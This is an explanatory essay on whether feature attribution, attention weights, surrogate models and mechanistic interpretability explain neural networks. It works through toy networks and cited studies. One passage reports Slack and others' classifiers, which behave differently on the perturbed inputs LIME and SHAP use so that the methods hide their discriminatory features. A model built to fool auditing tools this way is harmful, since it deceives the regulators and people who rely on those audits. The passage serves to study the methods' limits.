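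This defence works only if the question is specified. For network A at (1, 1), "each input scores 0.5" is neither true nor false without a method and a baseline, whereas "as both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, each accounts for half of the rise in the output" is true. Heatmaps often appear without this information, and readers may well assume that removing a bright region would change the output. That would be wrong for network A, where removing either input leaves the output unchanged.

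### Two networks with the same scores

We can test the second premise on networks A and B, because we know exactly how they work. With the baseline (0, 0), their Shapley values and hidden activations are:

| Input | Shapley values for A | Shapley values for B | A: $(h_1, h_2)$ | B: $(g_1, g_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
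| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |

The Shapley values match because they depend only on the outputs for the four rows of OR's truth table, where A and B agree. They would also match with any other baseline made of 0s and 1s.

At (1, 1), all of B's output comes through $g_1$, which receives only $x_1$, yet $x_2$ gets half the attribution. In A, both inputs feed both hidden units. The premise is therefore correct that the scores don't determine what produced the output.

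Attribution scores also leave many what-if questions unanswered. If $x_1$ rises from 1 to 2, for example, A's output stays at 1 and B's rises to 2, a difference nobody could predict from scores of (0.5, 0.5).

But the scores do determine the effect of one change. They add up to the difference from the baseline output, so if they sum to 1, setting both inputs to 0 would lower the output by 1. An occlusion score gives the effect of switching off one feature, and a gradient gives the effect of a tiny change. So the second premise is too broad. Attribution scores can determine how the output would change, but only for the changes the method compared.

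Testing more inputs would distinguish A from B, but not A from $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2))$, which computes the same function.

### Tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. For networks with millions of weights, researchers can't check this by reading a formula, so they use indirect tests, each of which measures a particular version of faithfulness.

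Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described an influential early test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that if a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

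Plain gradients changed in both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to score regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its crisp pictures hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no network. An edge detector would draw the same lines, so a person who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap may be wrong to think that the network recognized the bird by its outline.

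With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately when they took the signs of the scores into account. The shape survives partly because the formula multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores 0 whether the network is trained or random, so a white digit on a black background will show up in either case.

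Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later questioned how much the test proves. They pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so maps from trained and untrained networks may both highlight it. They designed tasks where the correct maps should differ. In one, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. Their trained network reached a test accuracy of about 77%. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for this network, but both photographs for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this version of the test, as plain gradients did.

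The scoring is also flawed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random maps don't resemble each other. They also argued that a faithful map should not change completely when the later layers are randomized. If a network's early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, so the lake should stay dark on the map however random those later layers are. Similarly, if we replace Network A's two output weights with random numbers, the inputs still enter only as a sum, so a faithful method should still treat them alike at (1, 1).

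Binder and colleagues compared how the randomization test and an occlusion test rank attribution methods. For the occlusion test, they hid parts of the image in order of their attribution scores, using blurred patches to keep the pictures fairly realistic, and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test, but the randomization test had ranked guided backpropagation last among the methods compared.

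Researchers still use the randomization test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) re-ran it and found that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier. The test is useful as a first screen, because a method that produces the same map for trained and random networks, on a task where the maps should differ, can't show what the network has learned. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about a method, because a method that produces only noise would also pass.

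Occlusion tests can miss changes inside the network. If we hide $x_1$ from network A at (1, 1), the hidden activations change from (2, 1) to (1, 0), but the output stays at 1. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, argue that large networks often do something similar, switching to redundant internal pathways while the output barely changes. Their paper is a condensed summary of ongoing work, so it is weak evidence for how often this happens. Even so, a good result on an occlusion test shows only that the scores predict the output when parts of the input are missing, not that they reflect the network's internal computation.

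### When attribution methods disagree

People who use feature attribution in their work often see methods contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but generally didn't expect the raw scores to match.

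Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measurements and applied them to six methods, including LIME, integrated gradients, plain gradients and a version of SHAP. For a network that classified news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored large patches, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

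The methods appeared to agree more about which features matter for a network trained on COMPAS data, partly because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so the lowest possible agreement was 60%.

In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations. They judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. In 86% of their responses about how to resolve a disagreement, they gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

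Disagreement does not show that any of the methods is wrong. One data scientist had seen one method count a bankruptcy towards the refusal of a loan and another count it against the refusal, and considered this a clear contradiction. But consider a network C with a single input:

$$C(x) = \text{ReLU}(3x) - \text{ReLU}(4x - 2)$$

Suppose a model's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, and then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. At $x = 1$ the gradient is −1, while integrated gradients from the baseline 0 give +1. Both are correct, because a small increase in $x$ would lower the output, but the output is still higher than it would be at $x = 0$. A data scientist has to know which of these facts she needs, and she can't learn that from a bar chart of scores.

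### What scores leave open about nearby inputs

Network C also illustrates a more general result about attribution. The simpler network $\text{ReLU}(x)$ gives the same outputs as C at 0 and 1, so any method whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline gives both networks a score of 1 at $x = 1$. If $x$ rises to 1.1, the output of $\text{ReLU}(x)$ rises to 1.1, but C's falls to 0.9. We therefore can't infer from the score whether raising the input will raise the output.

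*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get by itself. The paper considers a user who must choose between two hypotheses about a model near the input using only the scores, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls.

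The specificity of the user's rule is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are for the worst case among all the models under consideration. Someone who flips a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, and someone who always rejects the first hypothesis has 0 and 1. The theorem states that for any rule based on the scores,

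$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing. The proof constructs pairs of models like C and $\text{ReLU}(x)$. Take any behaviour near the input and any score you like. We can build a model that behaves that way near the input and then bend it further away, where the baseline is, until the feature gets the chosen score. Two models with opposite behaviour near the input can therefore have the same score.

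The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues say that features with enough distinct values would also work in place of continuous ones. The models under consideration must also include the bent functions from the proof. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

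These assumptions are mild, but a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the scores mislead people about ordinarily trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They tested whether the scores correctly indicated if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They found the true answers by raising and lowering each feature by up to 10% of its range.

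SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result is less worrying because the features were single pixels, and people who look at a heatmap usually want to know about whole regions. Lenders and doctors do ask about single features, such as income or blood pressure, so the results for tabular data matter more.

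Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published example of this kind of inference. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and others treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone could not justify this conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was false.

Bilodeau and colleagues also describe what remains possible. The gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, as long as the change is small enough. For larger changes, a user can run the model on many nearby inputs. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, $n$ random trials within a range $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a sensitivity of at least

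$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. For a single feature with $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially if several features can change together, and ten features would need about 20,000 trials. This is still feasible for a model that runs quickly. It requires no attribution method, but the user has to decide beforehand which question to ask.

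### Whether scores help people predict a model

If attribution explains a model, we might expect people who have seen the scores to predict the model's outputs better. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with five kinds of explanation for models that classified text or tables. LIME helped people predict the outputs for tables, but there was no clear evidence that it helped with text. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much they helped.

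A larger study produced similarly uneven results. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,150 people to learn to predict the decisions of image classifiers, with or without heatmaps. Heatmaps helped people predict a classifier that relied on the background to tell wolves from huskies, and one that identified leaves most people can't tell apart. They didn't help on a harder task with ordinary ImageNet photographs.

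The wolves are an easy case for a heatmap because the location of the evidence is most of what people need to know. When a classifier uses the same region of an image for two classes, people need to know what it detects there, which a heatmap doesn't show. Attribution can therefore explain some behaviour to some people, but a claim that a heatmap has made a model understandable needs testing.

### The dispute over attention

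In 2019, two papers about language models had a similar argument about different methods. Many language models use attention, in which a layer computes a weighted average of the vectors that represent the words. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they can look like scores for how much each word mattered.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this reading on networks for text classification, question answering and logical inference. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that gave almost the same output. They concluded that the original weights were not the reason for the output.

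Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights can't be set freely for each input, because the network's trained parameters compute them. They argued that a fair test would train a whole alternative network that makes similar predictions with different attention. They trained such networks, though how well this worked depended on the dataset. They then gave the original and alternative attention weights, held fixed, to a simpler model that processed each word separately. The original weights helped this model more, which suggests that they contained information about which words were useful for the task. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't disprove the first.

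Both sides are partly right, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer takes a weighted average of two words that both have the value 1, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The result is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1$, and any other weights that add up to 1 would give the same result. The network did use a weight of 0.9 on the first word to compute its output, but moving some of that weight to the second word would not have changed the output.

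Under the first premise of the argument against attribution, an explanation can identify either what produced an output or how that output would change. The attention weights in the example meet the first standard, but Jain and Wallace's test with alternative weights relies on the second. The two papers also disagree about experiments, but no experiment can settle which standard an explanation has to meet.

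Low correlation with gradients is weaker evidence against attention, because gradients measure only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Attention weights also have a problem that neither standard tests for. By the time the layer computes its average, the vector for one word usually contains information from neighbouring words, so a high weight on that vector doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

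### Explanations that the prediction is made from

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, apply a stricter version of the standard of production. They object that methods such as LIME and SHAP may only rationalize a prediction, and that a network not designed to produce attributions may not contain any for a method to discover. In their view, an explanation should directly underlie the prediction, a property they call explanatory alignment. The network must first compute attribution scores and then combine them with understandable features in one simple step to get its output.

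The last layer of most networks already adds up weighted features, but people usually can't tell what those features mean. Small networks are an exception. At the input (1, 1), network A's last step is $1 \times 2 - 1 \times 1$, where the features are the sum of the inputs and the amount by which that sum exceeds 1. Network B's last step is $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0$, where the features are $x_1$ and the amount by which $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$. If we accept these features as understandable, A and B have different aligned explanations, although their Shapley values are the same.

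For larger networks, Lobet and Chiaromonte propose Pointwise-interpretable Networks, or PiNets. A PiNet computes its output as

$$y = a + \sum_d \pi_d(x)\, z_d$$

where the $z_d$ are features that people can understand, such as pixels, $a$ is a constant, and the coefficients $\pi_d(x)$ are the explanation. In a linear model the coefficients would be the same for every input. Here an encoder and a decoder, which together form an ordinary deep network, compute new coefficients for each input.

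Alignment isn't enough, so Lobet and Chiaromonte add three criteria. An explanation should also be meaningful (it picks out the relevant evidence), robust (it doesn't depend on irrelevant context) and sufficient (the network would make the same prediction from the highlighted evidence alone).

PiNets were tested on synthetic images with up to four shapes, where the task was to detect whether there was a triangle. For each version of the design, 30 networks were trained on 1,000 images each. Their maps were compared with Grad-CAM maps for ordinary networks. A map's meaningfulness was the share of triangle pixels it highlighted multiplied by the share of other pixels it left dark.

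One version with an unsuitable decoder predicted accurately, but its maps looked random. These maps were perfectly aligned, since the network did add up the numbers in them, but people could learn nothing about triangles from them. With a better decoder, the maps highlighted the triangles, even though the training labels only recorded whether an image contained one.

When Lobet and Chiaromonte converted the maps to black and white at the best threshold, Grad-CAM still performed slightly better than the standard PiNet. Averaging ten PiNets, or training them to give stable explanations, made them perform as well as Grad-CAM. But finding the best threshold requires knowing where the triangles are, which users of real systems rarely know. Without a threshold, even a simplified PiNet tended to do better than Grad-CAM. The best maps were almost perfect and came from PiNets that were given the correct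 answer for 25 images during training.

In a more realistic experiment, a PiNet learned to estimate how much of a satellite image was under water, using only the total flooded area as a label. Its maps found 80% of the flooded pixels. A network with the same encoder and decoder, trained on hand-drawn flood maps, found 90%. The overlap between the predicted and true flood areas, divided by their combined area, was 0.26 for the PiNet and 0.33 for the other network. The PiNet did respectably for a network trained without flood maps, but neither network outlined floods precisely.

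PiNets show that attribution scores can identify what produced an output, at least in the last step, if designers build the network for that purpose. They don't show how the network arrived at the scores. For example, a PiNet for OR could give the inputs coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 at (1, 1), or 1 and 0. Both pairs would be aligned, and we would need to explain the decoder to learn why it produced one rather than the other. PiNets also can't provide post hoc explanations, so they can't help someone explain a network that is already in use.

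### Questions that attribution can answer

Whether attribution counts as explanation therefore depends on the question and on how the method works. It can answer these questions if certain conditions hold:

| Question | Suitable scores | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Would a tiny increase in this feature raise the output? | Gradient | The gradient exists, and the change is small enough |
| Would the output fall if this part were missing? | Occlusion | The replacement is a reasonable version of "missing", and only this part changes |
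| How do the features share the difference between this output and another one? | Integrated gradients or Shapley values | The baseline is the case people want to compare, and they accept the method's rule for sharing |
| Where might the network be relying on the wrong evidence? | LIME or a heatmap | Somebody then changes the suspicious part and runs the network again |
| What did the network add up in its last step? | The coefficients of a PiNet | The designers built the network this way |

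Suppose a network rejects a woman's loan application. If she asks why it accepted her neighbour's application and not hers, Shapley values with the neighbour's application as the baseline can give her a true but partial answer. Those values may mislead her if she wants to know what to change to get the loan, even if the lender calculated them perfectly. To answer that question, the lender should change the income or loan size in her application, run the network again, and tell her the result.

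## Whether every useful explanation simplifies the network

Anyone who has a network's weights can write a fully accurate explanation of any output by listing every calculation that led to it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls such a list the straightforward explanation. For network A, the list takes a few lines. The image classifier ResNet performs about 10 billion operations for one image, so reading its list at one operation per second would take more than 300 years.

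Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade explanations by criteria from the philosophy of science, and the complete list does well on many of them. It is about the network itself, refers to things that exist inside the network, goes from cause to effect without gaps, and could be refuted by an experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require these four properties of any mechanistic explanation, so they accept the list as valid. The list is also perfectly accurate, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input.

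On other criteria it does badly. It compresses nothing, it treats every input as a separate case, and it predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary, in their sense, if no small edit to it would increase

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures how complex the explanation is. Every edit must then cost accuracy or add complexity. A slight change to one weight in ResNet would normally make hardly any difference, so the exact value of that weight does little explanatory work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary the most important virtues, which makes the complete list a valid explanation but a poor one.

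### An argument from limited understanding

The example suggests a general argument:

1. To use an explanation, a person must be able to follow it.
2. People can follow only short descriptions.
3. A large network has no description that is both short and complete.
4. Therefore, every usable explanation of a large network leaves something out.

How short a description must be depends on who has to understand it. An engineer with a computer and a year to study the network can follow much more than a loan applicant with a letter from the bank. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that with enough time, good tools and well-chosen explanations, humans could understand everything important for the behaviour of suitable intelligent systems, or, in a weaker version, most of it. They call this the principle of explanatory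 optimism. They offer no argument that it is true, but they think research on the insides of networks depends on the weaker version.

The principle is compatible with the argument's conclusion, because it covers only what is important for the behaviour and so allows an explanation to leave out the rest. It also allows long explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect the length to grow more slowly than the number of parameters, but if it grew with the square root of that number, a network with a trillion parameters would still need an explanation a million items long.

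The third premise is true of some networks. Adebayo and colleagues showed that networks can memorize wrong labels. Suppose a network has memorized random labels from ten classes for 50,000 images. Each label carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so a complete account of those outputs needs about 166,000 bits, and almost certainly no rule would shorten it. But a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up some regularity, and regularities make short descriptions possible.

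### Small networks with short explanations

Size alone doesn't make the third premise true. We can extend network A to any number of inputs by letting $s = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$ and computing

$$\text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$$

With 20 inputs, the table for OR has more than a million rows. The explanation "the network adds up its inputs and subtracts whatever exceeds 1" is as short as it was for two inputs, and it gives every hidden activation exactly when each input is 0 or 1.

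That network was designed by hand, but researchers have also found short explanations of trained networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others worked out how a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) adds two numbers modulo 113. That is, it adds the numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113, as a clock adds hours modulo 12.

The network treats the numbers as positions on a circle. It represents $a$ by the sine and cosine of an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and does the same for $b$. It then combines the two angles, using identities such as

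$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder, because the cosine is then 1.

With a single value of $k$, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.998$, a very small gap. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of $k$. This widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 for one value usually scores much lower for another.

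Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this work as an explanation that matches the network's own steps, which means it must agree with the activations at each layer and not only with the outputs. The explanation fits on a page and gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs of numbers. But the trained weights only approximate sines and cosines, and the formula accounts for most, but not all, of the variation in the output scores, so finding the exact score for a particular pair still requires the weights.

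Whether the third premise is true therefore depends on what the description must cover. A short description of this network can fully account for its answers while leaving out the small irregularities in its scores. Large language models may not be as easy to describe, because nobody knows a short set of rules for writing good English prose, whereas people already knew a short solution to modular addition.

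### What the omitted details cost

Researchers can measure how much is lost when an explanation leaves out details by checking what it lets them prove. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a method for this called compact proofs, from work by Gross and others in 2024. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy. They then grade the explanation by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how much computation the proof takes. Without any insight into the network, they can still run it on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, and it corresponds to the straightforward explanation.

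For the version of network A with 20 inputs, running every input takes over a million calculations, but a proof based on the sum needs only two cases. If $s$ is 0, the output is 0, and if $s$ is 1 or more, the output is $s - (s - 1) = 1$.

Real weights are less exact. Suppose training left each weight into the hidden units within 0.01 of the ideal value of 1, and we count any output above 0.5 as "on". Each input that is on can then shift each hidden activation by up to 0.01 and the output by up to 0.02. A proof that uses only this limit on the output shift guarantees the right answer for rows with up to 24 ones, which covers every row if there are 20 inputs. If there are 100, a typical row has about 50 ones, and the proof covers fewer than one row in a million, even if the network gets every row right.

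A longer proof can give a stronger guarantee by adding up the actual errors in all 200 weights, many of which cancel. If the errors are spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, the worst total shift is typically about 0.33, which is small enough to guarantee every row. Leaving out the individual errors made the description "each weight is roughly 1" short, but it also weakened the guarantee.

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations of a network's mechanism led to tighter guarantees and more efficient proofs. Researchers can therefore compare explanations without asking whether people like them. However, nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models, which have more noise to account for.

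### Leaving out, approximating and saying something false

The argument from limited understanding shows at most that an explanation leaves something out, but a statement can leave out a great deal and still be true. For example, "Swapping the inputs never changes A's output" is true, though it omits nearly everything about the network.

An approximation can also be true if it is stated with its error. On the four rows of OR, A's output is always within 0.25 of $0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the linear fit from LIME's method. It would be false to say that A *computes* this formula.

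An idealization is a falsehood deliberately introduced into a model. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Underground map, which leaves out detail and also straightens lines that curve in reality. This rarely bothers passengers, who want to know where to change trains, but it would badly mislead anyone who used the map to plan a tunnel.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

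Rudin goes further than the argument from limited understanding and holds that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agreed with the black box completely would be equivalent to it, and people could use the explanation instead. So as long as anybody needs the black box, its explanation must differ from it in some cases and be wrong in those cases. Rudin adds that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who can't trust the explanation can't trust the black box either.

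This argument holds for the kind of explanation Rudin has in mind, a second model that imitates the first. For modular addition, the rule "add and take the remainder" reproduces every answer and makes the network unnecessary. But many explanations could not replace the model they explain. The statement that swapping A's inputs makes no difference is entirely true, but nobody could use it as a substitute for A. The same goes for a Shapley value with a stated baseline.

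Even a perfect imitation may not explain how the network works, as the decision tree for OR showed. Matching the network's outputs is therefore neither necessary for a true explanation nor sufficient for a good one. Rudin is still right that surrogate models are wrong in some cases when people have a reason to keep the original network. The remaining question is whether those errors make the surrogates useless.

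### Surrogates as idealized models

The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that it does not, because science is full of models that are partly false and still help people understand things. A standard example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT$$

which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. It treats the gas as a collection of particles that never interact. Real particles do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the pressure. Physicists can check this by adding correction terms for the interactions, and they find that the terms are tiny. The false assumption is useful because it tells people what they can ignore.

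Sullivan reports Fleisher's three reasons for viewing explanations from methods such as LIME in the same way. The explanations simplify the network, mark the features that make a difference to its output, and pick out one of its many causal patterns. A linear model that relies on snow to identify wolves gives a false account of how the network computes, but it directs people's attention to the snow.

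This shows that a false surrogate can be useful, but a particular surrogate may still be wrong about something important. The gas law leaves out interactions between molecules, which barely affect the pressure. LIME's scores for network A at (1, 1), however, approach zero if the method gives very little weight to copies with inputs switched off. Someone who treated these zeros as a similarly harmless omission would conclude that neither input matters, even though the two inputs are all that affect the output, and switching both off changes it from 1 to 0.

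Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, also defends simple, false models, but doubts that the usual theories of idealization fit them. By toy surrogate models he means rule lists and small decision trees that imitate an entire black box and that people without technical training can follow. He compares them with two kinds of idealization:

- In a Galilean idealization, scientists simplify because the accurate calculation is still too hard, and they expect to put the details back later. If somebody put all the details back into a surrogate, it would turn into the very model it was meant to explain.
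- In an Aristotelian idealization, scientists strip away everything except the true causes that matter. Páez thinks surrogates can't do this, because many different ones can be equally accurate and there is no known ground truth to choose between them.

The first point is close to Rudin's, although Páez uses it to defend surrogates. The second is less convincing, because a surrogate is meant to approximate another model, and anyone who can run that model can change a feature and see whether the output changes. They can do this even if there is no agreed truth about which features predict crime or illness.

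Páez concludes that people should treat a toy surrogate as a tool. A surrogate is good enough if it helps a particular user draw correct conclusions about the black box and use it successfully. His best example is a small decision tree that Bastani and others extracted from a random forest (a model that combines many trees) that classified patients by diabetes risk. The tree performed worse than the forest, but people correctly answered more questions about which groups were at risk with the tree than with a list of rules.

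Another of his examples supports Rudin instead. Jung and others used 165,000 court cases to build a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, without imitating a black box. The checklist considers only a defendant's age and previous failures to appear in court, and it did as well as random forests that used 64 features. This shows that a court could do without the black box, as Rudin recommends.

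Páez's standard of successful use can also rule out a surrogate that predicts the model's outputs well. The surrogate in Rudin's example predicts an arrest because a person is black, but the model it imitates doesn't use race. Even if the surrogate predicts the model's outputs well, anyone who used it to work out what would happen if only the person's race were different would get the wrong answer. It therefore fails for a user who needs to know this.

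### Telling a good idealization from a deceptive one

Sullivan wants to ask whether an explanation contains the right falsehoods, rather than whether it contains any. She contrasts the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM used to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 km, but that nitrogen from farms travels much further. It later dropped the 5 km limit because the limit put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, but only the nitrogen model distorted what people wanted to find out.

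Her framework, SIDEs (for separating idealizations from deceptive explanations), has researchers ask the following about a method:

- What is the explanation for, and is that purpose appropriate here?
- What kind of idealization does the method use, and what justifies it?
- Which values govern that kind of idealization, and which test shows whether the method lives up to them?
- Do the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits?

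An idealization succeeds if it meets the standard at every stage and the stages fit together. For the third question, Sullivan takes up the philosopher Michael Strevens's view that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference. She proposes three possible rules for testing this, where $b$ is the black box and $e$ is the explanation model:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Map | $b(x) = e(x)$ for every input $x$ |
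| Elimination | Removing any of the features that $e$ treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's decision unchanged |
| Probability | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold $t$ |

Elimination exposes the mistake of treating both inputs to network A as irrelevant at (1, 1), because removing both drops the output to 0. The decision tree for OR passes, because it treats only $x_2$ as irrelevant for this input, and removing $x_2$ doesn't change the output. (A tree that ignored $x_1$ instead would also pass.) But the tree breaks the map rule, because it doesn't match A on every input between 0 and 1.

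Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP risk failing at several stages. LIME's developers wanted to give users grounds for trust, but later researchers found that its explanations can manipulate trust. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the black box in only about 85% of cases and LIME often did worse, so both break the map rule. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests elimination directly. However, Slack and others built classifiers that behaved differently on real inputs than on the altered copies LIME and SHAP use, and both methods failed to show the classifiers' most important feature.

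This evidence supports some of Sullivan's conclusions better than others. Slack's classifiers show that a dishonest company could hide discrimination from these methods, which matters to a regulator, but they don't show how often the methods miss an important feature in a network that nobody designed to deceive. The map rule is also a harsh test for LIME, which tries to match a network only near one input. Sullivan makes her verdict conditional on the methods aiming at this kind of idealization.

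Her analysis of counterfactual explanations is more original. Sullivan counts the selection of counterfactuals as a form of idealization, and whether it succeeds depends on the purpose of the explanation. Supporters of counterfactual explanations say they can't be false, because they come from running the black box itself. If a bank's model would have approved a loan with 5,000 euros less debt, then it is true to say so. But there are usually many other changes that would also have reversed the decision, and a method has to select some of them.

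Suppose a bank refused an applicant a loan, and her race made the biggest difference to the model's output. An explanation of how the model produced that output must mention her race. Advice on how to get a loan next time will leave it out, because she can't change it, and will suggest paying off debt instead. The advice may be correct and still hide the discrimination if the bank presents it as the reason for the refusal. Sullivan considers such advice legitimate only if the bank makes clear that it is advice and not an explanation of the model's output.

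Good advice must also reflect the world outside the model. A method that explains the decision may treat income and years in the same job as independent if the model does. But somebody who changes jobs to earn more starts again at zero years in the new one. Sullivan cites a survey showing that most methods for giving such advice don't try to represent these causal connections, and she counts this as a failure of idealization.

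One of Sullivan's remedies is to use LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations together, so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Slack's attack on LIME, for example, did not work against SHAP, though the attack on SHAP also affected LIME. Chemists similarly use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions. But someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues studied had no principled way to do this. Sullivan also warns that several explanations at once can confuse people, so the remedy may suit engineers who audit a model better than it suits the model's customers.

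### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

Researchers at Anthropic built a more detailed kind of surrogate in 2025. Their method, circuit tracing, uses a replacement model to explain a language model's output for one prompt. In a language model, attention layers move information between words, and feedforward layers process the information at each word. The researchers trained an auxiliary network to reproduce what the feedforward layers compute, with only a small number of features from a very large set active at a time. People can give many of these features a name, such as "Texas". The replacement model is the original model with the auxiliary network in place of its feedforward layers.

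By itself, the replacement model is a rough imitation of the original. The best version the researchers tested gave the same most likely next token as the original in only about half of the cases. They therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt, adding an error term equal to the difference between the auxiliary network's result and the original layer's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information from each word is used in processing the others, and hold them fixed.

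The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. With the attention fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. The researchers can draw these contributions as arrows and remove the least important ones to produce an attribution graph.

The error terms guarantee the exact match, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose we replace network A with the linear fit $0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. At (1, 1), the fit gives 1.25, so we add an error term of −0.25 to get exactly 1. If we then set $x_1$ to 0 and keep the error term fixed, the corrected replacement gives 0.5, but the network still gives 1.

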